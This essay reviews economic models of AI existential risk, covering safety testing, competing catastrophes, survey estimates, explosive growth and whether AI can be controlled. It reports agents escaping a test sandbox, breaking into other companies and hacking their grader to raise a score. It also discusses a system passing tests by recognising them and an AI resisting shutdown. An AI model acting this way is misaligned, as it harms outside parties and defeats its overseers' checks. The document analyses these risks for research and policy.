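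*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from time. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while, so neither a quick trial nor a long wait in the laboratory would reveal them. In the model, society cannot reverse the technology's spread, and the firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does. The firm gains more than society if the technology works, or bears less of the damage if it does not.

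Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology and raises it only as evidence accumulates. The firm pays nothing for staying below the maximum. If it chooses to go more slowly than the limit allows, its caution also benefits society, so the regulator does not need to know why. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case outcome. The limit also remains worth enforcing at every later date, so the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance.

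Bostrom reaches a related conclusion from a different starting point. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, when researchers can study it rather than weaker predecessors. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

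He also models safety tests during the pause. The system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Apart from the safety progress between tests, one pass lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to 12%. The decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it fails. This policy does better than any fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

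The tests are this informative only if dangerous systems fail them as often as the model assumes. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would keep passing, so the estimated risk would fall while the real risk stayed the same.

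## Is AI one danger among several, and how large is it?

Tests can inform a decision about one system, but growth models need a broader figure, the chance of catastrophe per year or in a single draw. Economists disagree about which dangers that figure should cover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine AI with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change in one hazard rate, whereas Jones and Growiec consider AI alone. The choice matters because the value of averting one catastrophe depends on which others remain.

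### Dangers that make people poorer

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) analyses disasters that cut consumption but do not end civilisation. Its simplest example has two dates, no discounting and a γ (curvature of utility) of 2, so welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later). Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date, and each halves consumption.

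| What society averts | Welfare if prevention is free | Welfare if each prevention costs 35% of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | −4.73 |

Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides welfare by 1 − w. Society would pay up to 40% to avert one catastrophe, since −3/0.6 = −5. It would pay up to 33% if that catastrophe were the only one. The second danger raises the figure because it would leave people poorer, and a poorer society suffers more from each further loss.

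The same effect works in reverse, so averting one danger makes averting another less valuable. If each prevention costs 35%, both pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because each is worth 40% on its own. But after society averts the first danger, the future looks richer and averting the second is worth only 33%, so the best choice is to avert only one.

When society faces many catastrophes, it should avert the set that maximizes (1 + the sum of the benefits) / (the product of 1 + each cost). The benefit of averting a catastrophe is (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1, where w is the most society would pay to avert it alone. The cost has the same form, with the actual price in place of w. Society can judge each danger separately only when γ equals 1.

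Averting the worst danger first and then working down the list can also be a mistake. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. Society should avert the first if it can avert only one, but if it can avert any number, it should avert only the other two.

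They also applied the rule to seven real dangers, not including AI. With γ at 2, society should avert pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. The inputs for floods and storms come from long records, but those for terrorism and pandemics are largely the subjective guesses of a few authors.

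Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their argument depends on a wealth effect that models of this kind lack. In these models, people will pay the same share of consumption to avoid a given proportional loss whether they are rich or poor, so growth alone never makes them more careful.

### Dangers that kill

Because people can die only once, the value of reducing one extinction risk depends on the others. Health economists call this competing risks. A vaccine against one disease is worth less to a child who will probably die of another, and protection against the second disease makes the vaccine worth more. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that evaluations of health programmes miss this when they count only deaths from the targeted disease. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*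 (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), reports evidence that the United Nations immunisation programme reduced deaths from causes medically unrelated to the vaccines, apparently because people changed their behaviour.

Chang, an economist at Indiana University, found that protections against different risks reinforce each other only under certain conditions, and that otherwise people may spend less on one when they get more of another.

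For extinction, the argument implies that averting one danger is worth less when there are others. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risk by 1% of its existing level. If the total existential risk is r per century, humanity's expected future is about 1/r centuries, and a small permanent cut in the risk lengthens it by roughly the size of the cut divided by r². If r is twenty times higher, the same cut is therefore 1/400 as valuable. In one of Thorstad's cases, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50 when r is 1%, and $7,100 to $20,000 when r is 20%.

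The effect is just as large for AI. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction per century and everything else adds 9%. Permanently removing the AI risk would lengthen the expected future from about 4 centuries to 10. If everything else added only 1%, removing the AI risk would lengthen the expected future from 8 centuries to 99. People who work on AI because they value the distant future therefore also have a reason to want progress on pandemics.

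Other dangers reduce the gain from ending the risk from AI, but a high enough discount rate nearly removes this effect. With a discount rate ρ of 2%, ending a 0.1% yearly hazard from AI adds 2.4 years' worth of present welfare if there is no other danger, and 2.2 if other dangers add another 0.1%. With ρ at 0.1%, the gains are 500 and 167. Jones's main calculation counts only people alive now, so he can leave other dangers out. He notes that they would enter his model through the discount factor and would barely change the results if they are small.

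Pandemics fall between the two cases, because they kill many people but not everyone. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, find that society would give up more than 10% of consumption forever to avoid major pandemics, and that much of this willingness comes from the separate threat of economic collapse. This result depends on their treating death as equivalent to a large proportional cut in consumption, which hurts more when people are already poor. In Jones's utility function, poverty makes life less valuable, so a society that expected to become poorer would pay a smaller share of its consumption to survive.

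### AI as a cause or a cure

Assessing the risk from AI alone also leaves out its effects on the other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that some technologies, such as vaccines or advances in game theory that help avoid nuclear war, directly reduce risk. An aligned AI might produce many more such technologies.

Under Jones's adoption rule with γ at 2, a planner who expects AI to raise growth from 2% to 10% would accept a one-time existential risk of up to 4.9%. If the world also faces a 0.1% yearly existential risk from other causes, and AI would eliminate it, the acceptable risk rises to about 9.6%. The increase would be much greater for a planner with a lower discount rate.

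AI may also make the other dangers worse. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update of his estimates, Ord expects language models to make it easier to engineer and release a pathogen unless developers remove that ability. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but the chance that one of them can do so grows with the number of people who have the skill. He also expects faster progress in biology to leave less time to prepare for new risks. Among protective measures, he is most hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in wastewater, neither of which needs advanced AI.

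These effects can at least offset one another in a pooled hazard rate. A model of AI alone can include them only if someone estimates each one, which Jones and Growiec don't attempt.

### Where the numbers come from

Natural risk is the only one with a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on how long humans have already survived. At that rate, the human genus would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting the two million years or so that it has existed, and at higher rates the chance would have been even smaller.

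The 0.1% a year that Aschenbrenner uses is at least 870 times as high. It comes from the British economist Nicholas Stern, who had to choose a discount rate for his 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Stern argued that the main good reason to give future people's welfare less weight is the chance that they will never exist. He set this chance at 0.1% a year, without deriving it from evidence about weapons, pathogens or AI. Aird, who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates, left the figure out because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

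Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, from *The Precipice* (2020), are the most widely used breakdown by cause. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* includes several of them, and Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discuss the two for pandemics in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
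|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimate of the total risk is about one in six, and AI accounts for more than half of it. If he is right, most of the risk in a model that pools all dangers comes from AI. Spread evenly over the century, his AI estimate alone is slightly more than Stern's 0.1% a year, though the similarity is a coincidence.

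Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post's author finds even this range too narrow and is unsure what "unaligned AI" covers. The term could include only systems that seize power, or also those that make catastrophic mistakes, serve a malicious owner or destabilise nuclear deterrence. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios concern a takeover, so a figure that includes misuse would be too high for their model.

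In 2024, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path below the worst case, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

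Jones made up the yearly risk figures in his earlier paper. In his 2025 paper, he cites a survey to argue that his assumed one-time risk of up to 2% is cautious.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran that survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked every respondent about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in two different ways, using four wordings in all. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. Jones adds that the averages were above 10%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. At least one wording covered the next 100 years, while others set no date.

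The researchers who ran the survey warned that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that focusing on speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. Even if this criticism of priorities is justified, the risk of extinction could still be 5%.

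Forecasting tournaments have given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and had them debate their forecasts for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so it is weak evidence of their skill at judging an unprecedented event decades away. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT.

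The highest figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending a summit on existential security agreed to share their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The published figure is not tied to a specific cause and includes outcomes that people would survive. People who think the risk is small are unlikely to attend such a summit.

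The estimates therefore range from 0.38% to 25% partly because they come from different people answering different questions. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates differed eightfold.

### What a missing record does to a model

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why the risk from AI can't be estimated from past cases, as insurers do for rare events that have happened often enough. Analysts can fit a trend to deaths from terrorist attacks and extend it to larger attacks. AI has caused too few deaths to fit a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

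Survival since the first nuclear weapons tells us little about man-made risk in general. If the yearly hazard had been 0.01% since 1945, the chance of surviving the 81 years since would be 99%. At 0.1% it would be 92%, and at 1% it would be 44%. Our survival is therefore weak evidence against a yearly hazard of 1% and almost no evidence against 0.1%. For AI systems more capable than people, we have no comparable period to learn from.

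People may also worry most about the wrong danger. Suppose ten threats each carry a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. In 999 lists out of 1,000, at least one threat will appear to carry a 3% risk, and it will attract the most attention. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is a reason to lower the largest estimate on any list, by an amount that depends on how much the real risks differ.

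Economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that reproduce what they observe. Aschenbrenner could do this roughly for consumption growth and the value of life, but he had no observations with which to calibrate today's hazard. In his later simulation with Trammell, the chance of surviving forever is 65%. It rises to about 96% if the hazard curve is ten times lower and falls to about 1% if it is ten times higher. The economics determines the shape of the curve, but the chance of survival depends mostly on the assumed starting hazard.

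*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes from this that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. The essay accepts that waiting for concrete evidence might mean waiting too long, but notes that governments have to set priorities and don't plan for alien invasions. But a planner who ignores the forecasts still acts on some probability, because spending nothing is sensible only if the risk is low or money can't reduce it. Even a cutoff for acceptable risk is useful only if all the plausible estimates lie on the same side of it, and Jones's 4.9% cutoff is almost exactly the AI researchers' median.

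### Three estimates and one spending rule

Applying Jones's spending rule to three estimates of the risk, with the units matched and his other baseline values unchanged, shows how much the result depends on the estimate. The low estimate is the superforecasters' median, the middle one is the AI researchers', and the high one is the summit's, treated as if all of that risk were extinction caused by AI.

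The rule also depends on when the risk arrives, which the estimates don't specify. The table therefore compares two assumptions. One puts the whole risk at the end of the ten years of spending, and the other spreads it evenly over the period the question covers (a century for the AI researchers).

| Estimate | Best safety spending if the whole risk arrives in ten years | Risk in the next decade if spread evenly | Best safety spending if spread evenly |
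|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Nothing | 0.05% | Nothing |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | 0.5% | Nothing |
| 25% | About 25% of GDP a year | 3.8% | About 5% of GDP a year |

Under the rule, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, so for the middle estimate, whether the United States should spend about $2.5 trillion a year or nothing depends only on when the risk occurs. Spreading the risk evenly over time suits a state risk, but a transition risk from the first very powerful system belongs entirely in the decade when that system arrives.

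## How much must AI be able to do?

The arrival date of the first very powerful system and the benefits of running it both depend on what AI can do. Economists in this field start from very different assumptions about AI's abilities.

| Model | What AI can do | Growth with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2019), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) | Nothing specific, since AI is one technology among many | Ordinary growth of about 2% a year or less |
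| Acemoglu and Lensman | Improve faster than the old technology in every sector | 2.6% or 3.8% a year |
| Jones's gamble (2024) | Whatever it takes to speed up growth | 10% a year, or infinite consumption at once |
| Jones's most permissive case | The same, and halve the death rate | The same |
| Growiec and Prettner | All work essential to the economy, including the key decisions | 30% a year |

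In Jones's most permissive case, faster growth hardly matters. With γ at 2, the cutoff for acceptable existential risk falls only from 29% to about 26% if AI halves mortality but leaves growth at 2%. The willingness to accept such risks therefore depends mainly on the forecast that AI will halve mortality. An AI that only raised growth from 2% to 3% would justify a risk of 1.5%.

### How AI could speed up growth

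In standard growth models, such as Aschenbrenner's (2019), long-run progress depends on the number of researchers and therefore on population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* what would change if AI could replace human labour in general. They call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30% above its previous record in a single year.

In the main argument, AI systems do both research and ordinary work, and society can use its output to build more of them. Growth then keeps accelerating if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when all kinds of capital, including AI workers, rise by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%.

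Copying every factory, with its machines and AI workers, should double output, which makes the first number 1. For the second, Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States. Doubling all inputs then multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. If society reinvests the same share, inputs grow 2.5 times in the next round, which multiplies output by about 3.4. A 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, covers models whose predictions range from a moderate acceleration in growth to infinite output at a finite date, which Jones calls a singularity.

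Growth could also explode without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if society invested a share s of output and an AI worker cost less than s^(10/7) × $150,000. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. An investment share of 20%, which is common in Western countries, would then be enough.

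The $15,000 cost looks too low. The cost in their equation is the price of adding one AI worker to the stock, but $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's use. By their own hardware figures, a chip costs $60,000 with three years of electricity and does the work of 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 per worker. Society would then have to invest about 38% of output, and more once it had to replace worn-out chips. If prices halved every 2.5 years, the rate they cite, the cost would have fallen to around $16,000 by 2026. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which they also consider possible, the argument fails at 2023 prices under either calculation.

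### How much automation the gamble needs

Full automation may not be necessary for a large rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI does all but a fraction f of the economy's tasks at negligible cost, and that the people and machines released move to the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where ρ measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. More negative values mean worse bottlenecks. Estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the United States imply values between −1.2 and −0.14. With ρ at −1 the factor is simply 1/f².

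| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output, ρ = −1 | Rise in output, ρ = −2 | Longest transition that still gives 10% growth (ρ = −1) | Longest transition that still gives 30% growth (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 15 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 100-fold | 32-fold | 48 years | 18 years |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 97 years | 35 years |

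This formula gives a rough estimate of how much Jones's AI must be able to do. If the yearly risk is 1% and γ is 2, his society stops the AI once consumption is 57% higher than today's. If ρ is −1, cheaply automating about a fifth of all tasks would raise consumption by that much. If γ is 1 instead, the society runs the AI until consumption is 55 times today's, which would require automating about 86% of tasks.

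The formula exaggerates what AI could do soon because it assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour for the automated tasks. If AI could add only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could simulate at most 100 million workers, fewer than the American labour force.

### What could hold growth back

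Economists' main objection is bottlenecks. As AI makes some things very cheap, spending and labour shift to the tasks it cannot do, and those tasks limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which nearly complete automation can still bring only modest growth. The table shows why this does not rule out a large one-time rise in output, but the rise could take so long that growth does not look explosive in any single year.

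Land, energy and raw materials pose a different problem because society cannot build more of some of them. With the figure of 0.32 for research, Erdil and Besiroglu's condition still holds if the first number is as low as 0.68. Fixed resources could therefore account for almost a third of production before growth stopped accelerating. This result holds only if producers can partly replace the scarce resource with something else. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

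Governments could also restrict the training or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation might delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it. Developers find more efficient methods every year, so a limit on computing power becomes harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had abandoned them by the 1840s.

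Alignment failures can limit growth too, because firms cannot make full use of a system they do not trust. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tightened controls. A two-week pause has little effect on growth, but a society that had to pause repeatedly would grow more slowly than Jones assumes and would be exposed to the danger for less of the time.

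In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against much confidence in that figure, because it depends on using growth models far outside the conditions where those models have been tested.

### Do the benefit and the danger come together?

Jones suggests that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. Under his stopping rule, final consumption and total risk depend only on g/δ, the growth an AI brings divided by its yearly risk. If a weaker AI brought half the growth at half the yearly risk, society would run it for twice as long and end up with the same consumption and total risk.

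Which AI to build therefore depends on how steeply the danger rises with the benefit, not just on whether the two are linked. The table applies Jones's rule with γ at 2. The last column gives the rise in expected welfare compared with never using AI.

| AI system | Yearly risk | Years of use | Total risk | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 10% growth | 1% | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Weaker, 5% growth | 0.25% | 22 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
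| Weaker, 5% growth | 0.5% | 9 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Weaker, 5% growth | 0.7% | 3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Weaker, 5% growth | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Society should prefer a weaker AI system if the danger falls faster than the benefit as systems get weaker. If the danger falls more slowly, the stronger system is better, and the weaker one may not be worth using at all. Jones's calculation leaves out the extra years that slow growth takes, so it makes the weaker AI look somewhat better than it is.

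AI could be dangerous without producing much economic growth. A system could break into computer networks without robots or new factories. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, long before AI had brought growth close to 10%. Jones's rule would forbid an AI that raised consumption by only 1% a year if its yearly risk were above 0.17%.

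Gains from AI that cannot escape control can also make a dangerous AI less worth accepting. Suppose many specialised systems of this safer kind automated a fifth of all tasks and raised consumption by 57%. A year of life would then be worth ten years' consumption, and Jones's planner would no longer accept an AI that brought 10% growth at an existential risk of 1% a year. This is consistent with Growiec and Prettner's claim that explosive growth requires a takeover, since a 57% rise is far from explosive.

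### What the laboratories measured in 2026

AI research is the first industry in which outsiders can check whether AI speeds up the production of ideas. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied this question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models for about 11 weeks. It also held about 15 staff interviews, according to Zvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

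The index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses to track its models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

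METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. On the other hand, the index would understate future gains if Anthropic automated more of the research itself. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the newest internal model, but METR considers this very weak evidence.

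A doubling of progress may still require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps:

- Capability depends on computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
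- Researchers need computing power for experiments too. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she puts it at 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up today to perhaps 10 times.

The bottlenecks that economists expect in the whole economy thus also appear inside one laboratory. Similarly, Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and neither kind of work can replace the other, even instant coding can at most double their output.

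OpenAI measured the share of real assignments that its agents finish without help, using a classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November follow-up to the September post, reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for serving models.

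OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from researchers giving agents more suitable work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the newest models. OpenAI's explanation of its own progress differs from METR's account of Anthropic. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes a steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

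Neither study measured output outside an AI company. They support one step in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, that AI can speed up the production of ideas, but only in an industry where computers can check much of the work. They provide no evidence about robots, land or energy, or about how quickly other firms would reorganise.

The cost of agents is a further obstacle to economy-wide growth. In October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures imply a cost of roughly $400 for eight hours of agent work, or about $100,000 for a working year. That is several times the cost Erdil and Besiroglu used in their argument from cheap AI workers. The comparison is loose because the hours and spending figures may be different kinds of average, and list prices probably exceed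 OpenAI's costs.

### Centuries and months

Aschenbrenner's simulated society takes centuries to bring its hazard under control. AI is now changing much faster. METR also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, a tenfold rise in a year, compared with every seven months in the original estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI will probably outperform the best human teams at AI research at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

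Benchmarks may exaggerate this pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Using internal data from OpenAI, he finds that the length of real tasks the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But even progress several times slower would bring large changes within years, far sooner than in the growth models.

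The wealth effect needs much more time than that. In the calculation with Aschenbrenner's values, a third of workers should work on safety once people are about 13 times as rich as today, which takes 130 years at 2% annual growth. If AI itself raised growth to 30%, it would take about ten years. Even then, the wealth effect could keep up only if AI made people richer before it became dangerous, because otherwise society would be no richer, and no more willing to pay for safety, than it is today.

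In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster technological progress lowers cumulative risk if all risk is state risk. Passing through every level of technology ten times as fast, with the same policy at each level, would cut cumulative risk from 0.43 to 0.043 and raise the chance of surviving forever from 65% to 96%. But the restrictions would also have to tighten ten times as fast. In their simulation, people give up more than half of their possible consumption within 60 years of the peak, and at the faster pace they would have to do so within six.

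Learning by waiting is also slow at the rate Acemoglu and Lensman assume. A year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of a future one only from 20% to 19.2%. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow tenfold in that year, so the evidence gathered would mostly concern systems that developers had already replaced.

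## Can the danger be controlled, and by whom?

When AI changes within months, wealth and experience have little time to make people careful, so much depends on how far people can control the danger directly. Economists in this field usually assume that money or effort lowers the risk, that people can switch AI off or use less of it, and that one planner decides for everyone. Each assumption supports different conclusions, which fail if it is false.

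### Does effort lower the risk?

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, with β at 0.3, doubling safety output cuts the hazard rate by 19%. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2024 model, with β at 2, halving the share of possible consumption that people are allowed cuts the hazard rate by 75%. In both models, enough effort can bring the hazard rate arbitrarily close to zero. Jones's 2025 baseline is less optimistic: spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of the one-time risk, and no amount of spending removes more than half.

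The existential risk Kuznets curve leads to lasting safety only if safety work can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If alignment failures that nobody knows how to prevent kept the hazard at 0.01% a year, civilisation would last 10,000 years on average, but it would have no chance of lasting forever, however rich or patient people became. Safety spending would still be valuable, because a hazard of 0.1% a year would reduce that average to 1,000 years.

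A limit on how much risk money can remove also weakens the case for spending. Under Jones's rule, with the units matched and a one-time risk of 5%, the first dollar is worth spending only if money can eventually remove at least about a quarter of the risk. Someone who thinks research could remove only a tenth of it should spend nothing. The limit doesn't affect the cutoffs for acceptable risk that Jones, Growiec and Prettner calculate, because those calculations take the risk as given.

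The case for delay depends partly on whether safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, returns to the scenario of an 18-month advance to superhuman AI with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%, which makes delay worthwhile. If safety research had no effect, delay would only expose the world for longer to the systems already in use, and even laboratories acting together would not slow down. Someone convinced that research cannot make progress on alignment therefore has a reason not to build advanced AI, but little reason to build it slowly.

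Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

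In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

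In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts that people can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Thezvi adds that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if Amodei is right, but agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Recent failures show that alignment is still unreliable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei adds that the agents tried to hack the system that graded them, and that similar but milder incidents happened at other companies, including his own. In December 2026 the UK AI Security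 Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

These reports don't measure how much a given amount of work lowers the risk, which the models require. Developers' corrections after incidents show that effort helps with failures people can see, but they are weak evidence about a system that hides its failures, or about Growiec's filter, which allows only one attempt. Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research has no better source, since it comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%.

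### Can people switch it off?

Jones's rule for how long to run an AI assumes that society can stop it. With γ at 2, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the rule is to stop after four and a half years. If the AI instead runs forever, because it resists being shut down or because people have come to depend on it, the yearly risk never ends and society can decide only whether to start it.

That decision resembles accepting a one-time risk. For a planner who discounts the future at the rate ρ, a permanent hazard of δ destroys a share δ/(ρ + δ) of the future's value. With ρ at 2%, a yearly risk of 1% is about as bad as a one-time risk of one in three. Jones's planner, with the same γ and growth rate, would accept a one-time risk of no more than 4.9%.

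The table shows the highest yearly risk at which society should start an AI that brings 10% growth. It keeps ρ at 2% and Jones's assumption that consumption does not grow without AI.

| Can society stop the AI? | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, at any time | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| No | 1.1% | 0.27% |

When γ is 1, the planner would start an unstoppable system even if it had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Extinction would be certain eventually, after 100 years on average, but because utility has no upper limit, the planner values the wealth enjoyed before then enough to accept it.

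With γ at 2, society should never start the AI if the chance that it cannot be stopped is more than about 5%. Running it for four and a half years at a yearly risk of 1% raises expected welfare by a little over 1%, whereas being unable to stop it lowers welfare by about a quarter.

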